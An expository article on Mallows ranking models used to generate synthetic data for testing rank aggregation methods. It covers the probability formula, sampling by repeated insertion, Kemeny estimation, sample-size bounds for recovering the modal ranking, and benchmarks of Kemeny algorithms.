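# Mallows models as a synthetic testbed for rank aggregation

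## How a Mallows model generates rankings around a modal ranking

A Mallows model is a probability distribution over rankings. The most probable ranking is called the modal, central or reference ranking. The more pairs of items another ranking orders differently from the modal one, the less probable it is, and a single parameter sets how steeply the probability falls. The model is named after the statistician Colin Mallows, who published it in 1957.

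Researchers fit the model to existing rankings to estimate what a population agrees on and how strongly, and they sample from it to produce artificial rankings for experiments. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, describe sampling as one of the model's main uses and note that some researchers call the model the normal distribution over permutations.

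### Rank aggregation and the need for a known answer

Many of those experiments test methods of rank aggregation, which combine many rankings of the same items into one consensus ranking. The items can be election candidates, web pages or cyclists. The input rankings are called base rankings, and a set of n base rankings of the same m items is called a profile.

The choice of method can matter a great deal. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives a profile of 21 voters and three candidates, here called U, V and W:

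| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | U | W | V |
| 7 | V | W | U |
| 6 | W | V | U |
| 1 | U | V | W |

The plurality rule orders items by their number of first places. U has 8, V has 7 and W has 6, so the consensus is U, V, W. The Borda rule orders items by their average position in the base rankings, which is equivalent to giving an item one point for every item below it in each ranking. W has 26 points, V has 21 and U has 16, so the consensus is W, V, U, the reverse of the plurality order. Copeland's method orders items by how many others they beat in a head-to-head majority. W beats both U and V by 13 votes to 8, and V beats U by the same margin, so the consensus is again W, V, U.

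The 21 ballots don't determine which of the two orders is right, and perhaps neither is. Young distinguishes two traditions. On the relativist view, which dominates modern social choice theory, voters disagree because their preferences or values differ, and the aim is a fair compromise. On the rationalist view, which the eighteenth-century founders of voting theory held, voters disagree because they misjudge the merits of the options, and the aim is to find the ordering most likely to be true.

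Scoring methods by the rationalist standard requires the true ranking, which a file of ballots does not contain. With a generator, the tester picks a modal ranking to serve as the true one, draws n base rankings that scatter around it, passes them to the aggregation method and measures how far the output lies from the modal ranking. The tester also chooses how many base rankings to draw and how closely they agree. By contrast, Boehmer and colleagues point out that real datasets typically cover few items and contain a limited number of rankings.

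### The probability of a ranking

The model measures disagreement by Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. The distance between a b c and b c a is 2, because the pairs a–b and a–c change order while b–c does not. Kendall tau distance is also the minimum number of swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one ranking into the other, so some authors call it swap distance. For m items, it ranges from 0 for identical rankings to m(m − 1)/2 for a ranking and its reverse.

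Let d be the Kendall tau distance between a ranking r and the modal ranking. The model gives r the probability

P(r) = phi^d / Z

where phi, the dispersion parameter, lies between 0 and 1. Each additional reversed pair multiplies the probability by phi. At phi = 0 only the modal ranking can occur. At phi = 1 distance makes no difference and all m! rankings are equally likely, a special case that social choice theorists call impartial culture.

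Other papers use a parameter that increases with agreement. *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues, 2012) uses a consensus parameter, theta, and makes the probability of a ranking proportional to exp(−theta × d). This is the same model, with phi = exp(−theta). The minimum value of theta is 0, at which rankings are uniformly random.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. By definition it is the sum of phi^d over all m! rankings, but the sum factorises:

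Z = (1 + phi) × (1 + phi + phi^2) × … × (1 + phi + … + phi^(m−1))

Z depends on phi and m but not on the central ranking. For ten items, the formula replaces a sum over 3,628,800 rankings with a product of nine factors. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, note that computing Z is NP-hard for two natural alternative distances, which add up how many places each item has moved or the squares of those numbers. NP-hard means that no one knows an algorithm that stays fast as m grows. They say that most of the literature uses Kendall tau because its Z has a closed form.

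Three items are few enough to write everything out. Take a b c as the modal ranking and phi = 0.5. Then Z = 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and the six probabilities are:

| Ranking | Distance from a b c | phi^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| a c b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| b a c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| b c a | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| c a b | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| c b a | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

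The modal ranking is twice as probable as either of its neighbours and eight times as probable as its reverse, but more than six draws in ten still produce a different ranking. The modal ranking becomes rarer as the number of items grows. For ten items at the same phi, Z is about 296, so the modal ranking turns up about once in 296 draws. A few dozen base rankings of ten items will usually not include it, so an aggregation method cannot simply pick the most frequent ranking in the profile. It has to infer the modal ranking from rankings that are each partly wrong.

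### Drawing a ranking by repeated insertion

Listing every ranking and drawing one according to its probability is practical for three items but not for thirty. The standard alternative is the repeated insertion model, which Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter devised in *The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings* (2004) to connect two models of how people choose subsets of options, as in approval voting. Lu and Boutilier presented it as a sampling procedure in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (2014).

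The procedure takes the items in the order of the modal ranking and inserts them one at a time into a growing list. When the i-th item arrives, the list already holds i − 1 items and offers i positions. The new item goes to position j, counted from the top, with probability

phi^(i−j) / (1 + phi + … + phi^(i−1))

The bottom position is the most likely, and each step upward multiplies the probability by phi. Here is one draw worked by hand for the modal ranking a b c d at phi = 0.5. It uses the random numbers 0.81, 0.62 and 0.70, drawn between 0 and 1, and counts positions from the bottom up.

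1. Item a goes into the empty list.
2. Item b goes below a with probability 1/1.5 = 0.667 and above it with probability 0.333. The first random number, 0.81, is larger than 0.667, so b goes on top. The list is b a.
3. Item c goes to the bottom with probability 1/1.75 = 0.571, to the middle with probability 0.286 and to the top with probability 0.143. The second number, 0.62, falls between 0.571 and 0.857, the range for the middle. The list is b c a.
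4. Item d has four positions, with probabilities 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067 from the bottom up. The third number, 0.70, falls between 0.533 and 0.800, so d goes one place above the bottom. The finished ranking is b c d a.

The probability of these insertions is 0.333 × 0.286 × 0.267, or 0.025. The model's definition gives the same probability. In b c d a, item a has moved below b, c and d, so the distance from the modal ranking is 3 and the probability is 0.5^3 / (1.5 × 1.75 × 1.875).

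The agreement holds for every ranking. When the i-th item is inserted at position j, it goes ahead of i − j items that precede it in the modal ranking, which creates i − j reversed pairs. Later insertions never change the order of items already placed, so the reversed pairs add up to the Kendall tau distance d. When the insertion probabilities are multiplied, the numerators give phi^d. The denominators are the same in every draw, and their product is the constant Z. Since each ranking arises from exactly one sequence of insertions, this also proves the formula for Z.

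Repeated insertion samples exactly from the Mallows distribution, so the tester doesn't have to check whether a sampler has run for long enough. Lu and Boutilier show that its running time grows at worst with the square of m, and roughly in proportion to m when phi is not close to 1, because most items are then inserted near the bottom of the list. *MenuNet* (2026), a paper on mechanisms for matching markets, uses repeated insertion to draw exact Mallows samples for its experiments.

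### Expected distance and the order of a single pair

Repeated insertion also makes the model easy to analyse, because each item's jump is independent of all the others. The average jump of the i-th item is phi/(1 − phi) − i × phi^i/(1 − phi^i). At phi = 0.5 that comes to 0 for the first item, 0.333 for the second and 0.571 for the third. Adding up the jumps of all m items gives the expected distance of a random ranking from the modal one:

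E[d] = m × phi/(1 − phi) − (sum over i = 1, …, m of i × phi^i/(1 − phi^i))

For the three items above, the expected distance is 0.905, or slightly less than one reversed pair per ranking. Averaging the distances in the table, weighted by their probabilities, gives the same number. Uniformly random rankings of m items have an expected distance of m(m − 1)/4, which is 1.5 for three items. The normalised dispersion, or norm-phi, is the model's expected distance divided by this uniform value, which here is 0.905/1.5 = 0.603.

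A tester often wants to know something narrower: how reliably does one base ranking put a particular pair in the right order? Suppose that one item stands at position i of the modal ranking and another at a lower position j, and write k = j − i + 1. The first item precedes the second in a random ranking with probability

k/(1 − phi^k) − (k − 1)/(1 − phi^(k−1))

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) gives this compact version with exp(−theta) in place of phi, and Boehmer and colleagues prove an equivalent one. Both divide by zero at phi = 1. *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) avoids this with a version built from sums. For a gap of g = j − i, the probability is 1 + 2 phi + … + g × phi^(g−1), divided by the product of (1 + phi + … + phi^(g−1)) and (1 + phi + … + phi^g). At phi = 1, this correctly equals one half for every pair.

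These formulas depend only on the gap between the two items, not on their absolute positions or the total number of items, a result that Boehmer and colleagues credit to Mallows. This follows from building the ranking by insertion. Items below both members of the pair in the modal ranking are inserted after them and cannot change their order. Items above both are also irrelevant, because the ranking could equally be built from the bottom item upward, so only the items between the two matter.

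At phi = 0.5, two items that are adjacent in the modal ranking appear in the same order in a sampled ranking with probability 0.667. The probability rises to 0.762 for items two places apart, 0.838 for three places, and 0.992 for nine places, the distance from first to last among ten items. Most of the noise in a Mallows profile is therefore in the order of items that are close together in the modal ranking, so the broad order is easier to recover than the order of neighbours.

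### Condorcet's version: pairwise judgements with restarts

The idea behind the model goes back to a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher. He treated voters as people who are trying to find the decision that best serves society but sometimes judge wrongly. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) states his noise model in modern terms. A voter compares every pair of items and orders each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of the other pairs. If the answers form a cycle, such as a above b, b above c and c above a, the voter discards all of them and starts again.

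This process yields exactly the Mallows model. Write M = m(m − 1)/2 for the number of pairs. A ranking at distance d from the true one requires d wrong answers and M − d right ones, which has probability p^(M−d) × (1 − p)^d. That is p^M × ((1 − p)/p)^d. The factor p^M is common to all rankings, and restarting after a cycle rescales them all alike, so what remains is phi^d with

phi = (1 − p)/p

The worked example at phi = 0.5 thus corresponds to voters who judge each pair correctly two-thirds of the time. The table compares the three scales and their effect on three items.

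| phi | theta | p | Probability of the modal ranking (m = 3) | Expected distance (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.833 | 0.672 | 0.392 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.381 | 0.905 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.556 | 0.228 | 1.297 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 1.5 |

Mallows arrived at the model by a similar route. *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (Marden, 2017) describes an earlier, more general scheme, usually credited to Babington Smith, in which each pair of items has its own probability and the judge repeats all the comparisons until they are consistent. That scheme needs m(m − 1)/2 parameters for m items. Mallows proposed several simplifications, and the best known gives every pair the same p.

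Marden warns that p, the chance that a comparison made on its own is correct, generally differs from the chance that the finished ranking has the pair in the right order, because discarding cycles favours some outcomes over others. In the Mallows model, the two probabilities are equal for items adjacent in the modal ranking, at 0.667 in the example. For the outer pair a and c, the finished ranking is right with probability 0.762, even though the voter judges that pair no more accurately than any other.

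Condorcet's process is nearly useless as a sampler beyond a few items. With three items and p = 2/3, two attempts in nine produce a cycle and must be discarded. With ten items and the same p, only about one attempt in 280,000 gives a consistent ranking. Repeated insertion draws from the same distribution without restarts.

### Why the Kemeny ranking is the best guess

Condorcet asked how to infer the truth from votes. With two options, the best guess is the majority's choice. In an example of Young's, 100 people who are each right 60 percent of the time split 55 to 45. That split is about 58 times more probable if the majority is right than if the minority is. Choosing the hypothesis that makes the data most probable is called maximum-likelihood estimation, and the Mallows model extends it to whole rankings.

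Suppose that the n base rankings are independent draws from a Mallows model with an unknown modal ranking s. The probability of the whole profile is the product of n terms of the form phi^d / Z. Multiplying them adds the exponents:

P(profile) = phi^D / Z^n, where D is the total Kendall tau distance from s to the n base rankings

Z does not depend on s, and when phi is strictly between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent means a larger probability. The most likely s is therefore the ranking with the smallest total distance to the base rankings, though several rankings can tie for the minimum. That ranking is by definition the Kemeny ranking, named after John Kemeny, who proposed it as an aggregation rule in 1959. It does not depend on phi, so one can estimate the modal ranking without knowing how noisy the voters are.

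Condorcet's own example has sixty voters and a cycle. Of the sixty, 33 place a above b, 42 place b above c and 35 place c above a, so every option loses to one of the others. Young counts, for each of the six possible rankings, how many of the 180 pairwise votes agree with it:

| Ranking | Votes in agreement | Total distance D |
|---|---|---|
| b c a | 104 | 76 |
| a b c | 100 | 80 |
| b a c | 94 | 86 |
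| c a b | 86 | 94 |
| c b a | 80 | 100 |
| a c b | 76 | 104 |

The Kemeny ranking is b c a, which breaks the cycle by reversing the narrowest of the three majorities, a over b. It leads a b c by only four votes, but each vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1/phi, so at phi = 0.5 the data are 16 times as probable under b c a as under a b c.

Condorcet solved the problem of finding the most likely ranking for three options. According to Young (1988), he became confused when there were more than three and did not reach the correct answer. Kemeny defended his rule by axioms, without reference to a true ranking. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young connected the two approaches by showing that Kemeny's rule is the statistically correct one for finding the most likely ranking. He also corrected Condorcet by showing that the Borda rule sometimes gives a better estimate than the majority winner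 when the goal is to pick the single best option rather than the whole ranking.

The derivation explains why experiments on Mallows data so often use the Kemeny ranking as the benchmark, but this ranking is still an estimate and can differ from the modal ranking. In the extreme case of a profile with one base ranking, the Kemeny ranking is that base ranking, which matches the modal ranking only 38 percent of the time in the three-item example. Scoring a method by its distance from the modal ranking is therefore a different test from scoring it by its distance from the sample's Kemeny ranking, and the two converge only as n grows. The second test also takes a lot of computation, because finding a Kemeny ranking is another NP-hard problem, as Meilă and colleagues note.

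### Reading the parameters in other papers

Notation for the model varies, and the same parameter value can have opposite meanings in two papers. In *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) and *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, phi appears inside the exponential, in the role of theta. *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) instead uses a theta between 0 and 1 in the role of phi. It also describes theta as the probability of an inversion, which is too strong because at a value of 0.5, neighbours in the modal ranking are reversed with probability one third, and items further apart are reversed less often.

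Vitelli and colleagues use a third scale, alpha, which equals m × theta. Lu and Boutilier define p as the probability of an error, so their phi is p/(1 − p). Marden uses "Mallows' φ model" and "Mallows' θ model" in his notes for two separate models, and only the first is described here. In the second, the chance of judging a pair correctly depends on how far apart the two items are ranked. Fligner and Verducci's 1986 generalisation has a separate theta for each stage of building the ranking.

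These differences can lead readers to misjudge what an experiment tested. A setting of 0.1 produces nearly identical rankings if the parameter is phi, but nearly random ones if it is theta. The quickest way to tell which one a paper uses is to find the value at which its model becomes uniform, which is 1 for phi and 0 for theta.

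## How many rankings it takes to recover the modal ranking

With few base rankings, even the Kemeny ranking often differs from the modal one. Caragiannis and colleagues ask how many rankings drawn from a Mallows model a rule needs in order to return the modal ranking with probability at least 1 − epsilon, whichever ranking is modal. They have crowdsourcing in mind, where every extra ranking takes time and money. They prove their results as theorems and use no simulations. The rule must recover the modal ranking exactly, so one that swaps the ninth and tenth of ten items has failed.

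For a fixed phi below 1, they prove the following bounds.

| Rule | Base rankings needed |
|---|---|
| Any rule | At least in proportion to ln(m/epsilon) |
| Kemeny | No more than any other rule |
| Rules based on pairwise majorities | At most in proportion to ln(m/epsilon) |
| Borda | At most in proportion to m² × ln(m/epsilon) |
| Plurality | At least in proportion to (1/phi)^m |

The result for Kemeny assumes random tie-breaking and depends on a symmetry of the Mallows model. As the maximum-likelihood rule, Kemeny has the best average success over all possible true rankings, but the question here concerns the worst case, and Caragiannis and colleagues construct a small noise model in which the rule with the best average success does not have the best worst-case success. In the Mallows model, Kemeny has both, because relabelling the items turns any modal ranking into any other, so Kemeny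 succeeds equally often on all of them.

When the pairwise majorities contain no ties or cycles, they determine a single ranking. The third row covers the large class of rules that return that ranking whenever it exists. The class includes Kemeny and Copeland, as well as Slater's rule, which contradicts as few majorities as possible, and the ranked pairs and Schulze methods, which resolve cycles by the strength of the majorities. These rules differ only on profiles where the majorities contain a tie or a cycle.

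### The proof, worked for ten items

In an example with ten items, phi = 0.5 and epsilon = 0.05, every rule in the class returns the modal ranking if the majority is right on all 45 pairs. It is therefore enough to limit the chance that the majority is wrong on at least one pair.

Start with one pair. Take any ranking that has the pair in the right order and swap the two items. The new ranking is at least one reversed pair further from the modal ranking, so it is at most phi times as probable. The wrong order is therefore at most phi times as probable as the right one, and the expected margin per ranking, meaning the probability of the right order minus that of the wrong order, is at least

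delta = (1 − phi)/(1 + phi)

Here delta is 1/3, the exact margin for neighbours in the modal ranking. The bound doesn't depend on the number of items, which is why the number of rankings needed grows so slowly as items are added.

Now count each base ranking as +1 if it orders the pair correctly and −1 if it does not. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expectation, puts the chance that the total is zero or negative at no more than exp(−n × delta²/2), or exp(−n/18). The chance that at least one of the 45 majorities fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the union bound. It remains to solve

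45 × exp(−n/18) ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≥ 18 × ln 900, or 123 rankings. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and the same calculation gives 208.

The constant in the published proof is four times too small. It would give 35 as the number of rankings needed for ten items, but with 35 rankings the majority still has a 2 percent chance of ordering each of the nine neighbouring pairs wrongly. The error does not affect the logarithmic growth.

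The estimate of 123 rankings is higher than necessary because the calculation treats every pair of items as if it were as hard to order as neighbouring items. With the exact binomial probability for each pair instead of Hoeffding's inequality, 55 rankings are enough.

The lower bound for all rules comes from the nine rankings that differ from the true modal ranking by a single swap of neighbours. Any profile of n rankings is at most 2^n times as probable under the true modal ranking as under one of these nine. If a rule is right 95 percent of the time whichever of the ten rankings is modal, it must therefore return each of the nine wrong answers with probability at least 0.95 × 0.5^n. The total probability of these errors can be at most 5 percent, so n must be at least 8.

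### Why plurality needs so many more

Plurality counts only first places, and items low in the modal ranking rarely come first. The item at position i of the modal ranking comes first with probability proportional to phi^(i−1). With ten items and phi = 0.5, the ninth comes first in about one ranking in 512 and the tenth in about one in 1,023. Plurality cannot order these two items until at least one of them has come first in a sampled ranking.

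The inequality in the paper's proof requires at least 154 rankings for these settings. The actual number needed is higher, about 9,000 by a normal approximation, because the ninth item must also receive more first places than the tenth. With 20 items, the inequality alone requires about 157,000 rankings, while 149 are enough for any majority-based rule.

An experimenter who lowers phi to make a task easier makes it harder for plurality, because voters who nearly agree put the bottom items first even less often. At phi = 0.2 and ten items, plurality needs more than 183,000 rankings, while 31 are enough for the majority-based rules.

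The veto rule, which orders items by how seldom they come last, recovers the bottom of the ranking easily but the middle with difficulty. Rules that give a different score to every position do better. For these, Caragiannis and colleagues prove a polynomial bound on the number of rankings needed, which depends on how uneven the steps between consecutive scores are. Borda's steps are all equal, which gives the figure in the table. The harmonic rule gives scores of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and its bound grows roughly as m^6.

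### What is known about Borda

Ali and Meila (2011), in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, credit Fligner and Verducci with the older result that Borda is asymptotically optimal when the data come from a Mallows model. Its disadvantage against the maximum-likelihood ranking disappears as the number of rankings grows, because the items' expected positions follow the modal order and their observed average positions settle close to the expected ones. The result does not establish how many rankings are enough.

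Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024) remove the factor m² from the Borda bound in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings*. The earlier proof allowed an item's position to vary over the whole ranking. They show that an item lands at any given position k places from its modal one with probability at most phi^k, so its spread stays limited however many items there are. For any fixed phi below 1, a number of rankings proportional to ln(m/epsilon) is therefore enough for Borda, as it is for the majority-based rules.

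The theorem establishes that Borda's requirement grows no faster with m than Kemeny's, but its constants are very large. At phi = 0.5 and ten items, its formula gives several million rankings, compared with about 17,000 from the older bound, and it gives the smaller number only above roughly 200 items. Neither figure is a useful estimate of how many rankings Borda needs in practice.

Young argued for using Borda to find the single best item when noise is very high. According to Elkind and Shah's *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, his argument rested on an example and appears to be flawed, because his calculations seem to allow cyclic judgements that the Mallows model discards. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah later gave a correct version in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*. The item most likely to be the best is always a Borda winner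 as phi approaches 1, and always the top item of a Kemeny ranking as phi approaches 0.

Both limits come from the same sum. If every modal ranking is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that item a is the best is proportional to the sum of phi^D over all rankings with a on top, where D is the total distance to the base rankings. When phi is close to 0, the term with the smallest D, which belongs to a Kemeny ranking, outweighs the rest. When phi is close to 1, phi^D is approximately 1 − D × (1 − phi), so the sum is largest for the item with the lowest average D over the rankings that put it on top. Comparisons among the other items add the same amount to this average whichever item is on top, so the lowest average belongs to the item with the fewest pairwise votes against it, which is the Borda winner.

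In a profile of 11 rankings from Caragiannis and colleagues, the better choice of winner depends on how noisy the voters are. Four rankings are a b c, two are b a c, three are b c a and two are c a b. The majorities give a b c, which is also the Kemeny ranking, while Borda gives b a c. Up to a common factor, the likelihood that a is the best item is 1 + phi^7, and the likelihood that b is the best is phi + phi^2. Item a has the higher likelihood when phi is below about 0.64, and b has the higher likelihood above that, when voters are noisier.

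### When a test can tell rules apart

The bounds matter when designing experiments on Mallows data. The table shows the same calculations for ten items and epsilon = 0.05 at four noise levels.

| phi | Fewest rankings with which any rule could succeed | Enough for every majority-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 123 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 1,102 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 4,912 |

With 200 base rankings at phi = 0.5, the majority-based rules all return the modal ranking in more than 99.9% of trials. Kemeny and Copeland therefore tie at those settings, which is little evidence of how they perform on harder data. Their results differ when there are few rankings or phi is close to 1.

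In that region, the best rule also depends on how accuracy is scored. Kemeny has the highest chance of recovering the correct ranking exactly, but a rule that does so less often can still be closer to it on average. *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error* (2016) measures the expected distance from the correct ranking, and in its experiments on Mallows-based and real data, Copeland has a smaller error than Kemeny.

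High noise also reduces the amount of corrupted data that Borda is guaranteed to withstand. As phi approaches 1, the expected positions of all items converge on (m + 1)/2, the middle of the ranking. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) uses this to show that the guaranteed amount shrinks to zero.

### If the noise is not Mallows noise

All these counts assume that the voters' errors follow the model. Elkind and Shah call the model "somewhat unrealistic", and Caragiannis and colleagues say that real noise will not fit it even approximately, citing an experiment in which human errors were far from its predictions. They drop the count and require only that a rule return the true ranking with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of rankings grows. This weaker requirement lets them allow any noise model in which a ranking's probability depends only on its distance from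 the truth and falls as that distance grows, however quickly or slowly.

Under the Kendall tau distance, every majority-based rule passes, and so does a second large class based on positions, which includes Borda, plurality and all other scoring rules. The paper also gives the exact condition that any other distance must meet for each class to pass. For the majority-based rules, each pair must be in the true order in at least half of the rankings within any given distance of the truth. The condition for the second class is similar but concerns positions. Two other common distances meet both conditions: the footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved, and the maximum displacement, which records only the largest move.

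Under some distances, plurality cannot recover the modal ranking however many rankings it has. The Cayley distance, for example, is the smallest number of swaps needed to turn one ranking into another, where any two items can be swapped, adjacent or not. If the modal ranking is a b c, then b a c and c b a are both one swap away, and b c a and c a b are both two swaps away. Items b and c are therefore equally likely to come first, so plurality cannot order them.

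*Modal Ranking* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) proves that, within a family containing nearly all well-known rules, only one recovers the true ranking with enough votes whatever distance the noise model uses. That rule returns the ranking that occurs most often in the profile. A small example shows how majority-based rules can fail. Suppose the true ranking is b a c, and voters report b a c with probability 4/9, a b c with probability 3/9 and a c b with probability 2/9. The true ranking is the most common, but five voters in nine put a above b, so the majorities converge on a b c.

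This robustness requires a large sample. On Mallows data with ten items and phi = 0.5, picking out the modal ranking by frequency takes more than 10,000 rankings, because that ranking is rare and only twice as common as each of its nine nearest neighbours.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) estimates the distance from the data along with the central ranking, and proves that the estimated ranking still converges to the true one. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (2020) addresses a problem that Caragiannis and colleagues left open, where each voter ranks only some of the items. If each pair of items is guaranteed to appear together in at least a fraction p of the rankings, the number of rankings required grows in proportion to 1/p and remains logarithmic in m.

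*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) lets an adversary replace some of the rankings. Exact recovery is then not always possible, so the goal becomes an approximate answer. This departs further from the Mallows model than changing the distance does, because the distance-based families all assume that the true ranking is the single most probable vote. If voters share a bias, the most probable vote is a wrong ranking, and additional votes make that wrong answer more certain.

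### Lehmer codes, a method with a Mallows guarantee

Researchers also use recovery theorems to justify new methods. Li, Mazumdar and Milenkovic (2017) designed the method in *Efficient Rank Aggregation via Lehmer Codes* to be fast enough for very large datasets. They fix an arbitrary order of the items. For each item in a base ranking, they count how many of the items before it in the fixed order are ranked below it. These counts form the ranking's Lehmer code. With the fixed order a b c d, the ranking b c d a has the code 0, 1, 1, 1, because b, c and d are each ranked above a. If the fixed order is the modal ranking, the code lists the upward jumps in the repeated insertion procedure.

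The algorithm takes the median or the most common value of each number across the base rankings, then decodes the result into a ranking. Each number can be handled separately, so the work is easy to split across processors. For the three rankings b c d a, a b c d and a c b d, the medians are 0, 0, 1, 0, which decode to a c b d. Their Kemeny ranking is a b c d. The results differ because c comes before a in the first ranking and before b in the third, and the median doesn't distinguish between these cases.

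Li and colleagues say a worst-case guarantee for the method appears hard to prove, so they give one for Mallows data instead. The median version recovers the modal ranking from a number of rankings logarithmic in the number of items, m, if phi is below 0.5. The version that uses the most common value does so if phi + phi^2 < 1 + phi^m, which for ten items means a phi below about 0.62. At phi = 0.5, their formula for this version requires about 27,000 rankings.

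The algorithm can fail when phi is above the upper limit. With four items and phi = 0.9, the third item of the modal ranking appears in third place with probability 0.256 and in fourth place with probability 0.262. If that item comes last in the fixed order, the algorithm will put it fourth, and more data will not correct the mistake. The example also contradicts a passing remark by Caragiannis and colleagues that sorting items by their most frequent position recovers the modal ranking in the limit, because the third and fourth items both appear most often in fourth place.

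Li and colleagues also ran simulations with ten items and 50 base rankings, varying theta from 0 to 1. They measured each method's average distance to the base rankings and compared it with that of a much slower linear programming method, which always did best. When theta was 0.6 or more (phi of 0.55 or less), the Lehmer methods' average distance was almost the same as the linear programming method's, and at higher noise it was slightly larger. On 10,000 real rankings of 100 jokes, it was about 2 percent larger.

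In the later paper with Sima and Rana, Milenkovic compared Lehmer codes directly with Borda. The Borda guarantee holds for every phi below 1, while the Lehmer guarantee still holds only for phi below an upper limit. Sima and colleagues report that Borda reconstructed the consensus with excellent accuracy on all the data they examined.

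## Comparing 104 algorithms for the Kemeny ranking

The sample-size theorems assume that someone can compute the Kemeny ranking from the base rankings. With 50 items, there are about 3 × 10^64 possible rankings. The search needs only the share of base rankings that put one item ahead of the other for each of the 1,225 pairs. The difficulty comes from cycles among the pairwise majorities. When there is a cycle, every ranking overrules some majorities, and the Kemeny ranking is the one whose overruled majorities have the smallest total margin. Cycles overlap, and reversing one pair can break several of them or create new ones, so an algorithm cannot resolve them one at a time. Ali and Meila note that the problem is NP-hard even with four base rankings.

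NP-hardness is a property of the worst profiles, and a typical profile may be much easier. Meilă and colleagues designed an exact search that builds the ranking from the top and abandons any beginning that cannot lead to the minimum. In the worst case it goes through all m! orders of the m items. In the best case, which it reaches when theta is large, it creates only m(m + 1)/2 − 1 partial rankings, or 1,274 for 50 items. There is no practical theoretical estimate of where a particular profile falls between these extremes, so testers need experiments on profiles of graded difficulty, which a Mallows model can supply. They use theta to control how hard the computation is, and the modal ranking matters much less than it does in a recovery test.

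### The algorithms and the data

In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, Ali and Meila ran 104 algorithms on 49 datasets. They recorded each algorithm's running time and the total Kendall tau distance from its output to the base rankings. They did not measure the output's distance from the Kemeny ranking, because many of their datasets have more than one.

Two of the algorithms are exact if they run to the end. The first, an integer program, gives each pair of items a 0-or-1 variable for which comes first, and forbids cycles among any three items. The second, branch and bound, is the tree search of Meilă and colleagues. Ali and Meila usually capped its memory, which makes it faster but only approximate.

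The approximate algorithms include Borda, Copeland and several standard sorting procedures that compare two items by majority vote. When the majorities form cycles, different sorting procedures return different rankings. Local search starts from a finished ranking, moves each item in turn to the position that lowers the Kemeny score most, and stops when no move lowers it further. Many of the 104 entries combine algorithms, with one starting from another's output.

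| Data | Items | Base rankings | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, theta = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 | 10 or 50 | 100 | 6 |
| Mallows, theta = 0.1 | 10 or 50 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Plackett–Luce | 10 or 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Uniformly random | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Web searches | 275 to 348 | 4 | 37 |
| Ski races | 59 | 16 | 1 |

The Plackett–Luce model gives every item a positive weight and fills a ranking from the top, picking each item from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights here were 10, 9, …, 1 for ten items and 50, 49, …, 1 for fifty.

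For the web data, Ali and Meila sent 37 queries to four commercial search engines and kept the top 100 results from each. The ski data come from both runs of eight women's World Cup giant slalom races in the 2008–2009 season.

Their theta values are easier to interpret when the formula for E[d] is used to convert them into the average share of pairs that a base ranking reverses. At theta = 0.1 and 50 items, phi is 0.905, the first term of the formula is 475.4 and the sum to subtract is 155.6. That leaves about 320 reversed pairs out of 1,225, or 26 percent, compared with 50 percent for uniformly random rankings. The shares below are calculated from the formula and do not appear in Ali and Meila's paper.

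| theta | Pairs reversed, 10 items | Pairs reversed, 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| 0.01 | 49.3% | 47.1% |
| 0.1 | 43.1% | 26.1% |

Theta varies by a factor of 100 across the settings, but four of the six combinations are close to uniform. Ali and Meila found little practical difference between theta = 0.001 and theta = 0.01 with 50 items.

### Speed against cost

The hardest Mallows case was 100 rankings of 50 items at theta = 0.001. The integer program found the optimum in about 20 seconds on eight processor cores. Local search was about 100 times faster and reached the optimum or came very close to it. Branch and bound with capped memory took about as long as local search and ended roughly 0.2 percent above the optimum. Borda was about 100 times faster than local search, and every algorithm that found a better ranking than Borda took more than ten times as long.

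The trade-off was similar on the other datasets. Many algorithms took as long as local search and returned worse rankings. Ali and Meila conclude that only two choices are reliably good: Borda when time matters most, and local search or branch and bound when ranking quality matters most. Copeland is a minor third option, slower than Borda but usually with slightly better rankings. With ten items at theta = 0.001, it was the fastest algorithm to reach the optimum, which Borda and 21 others missed.

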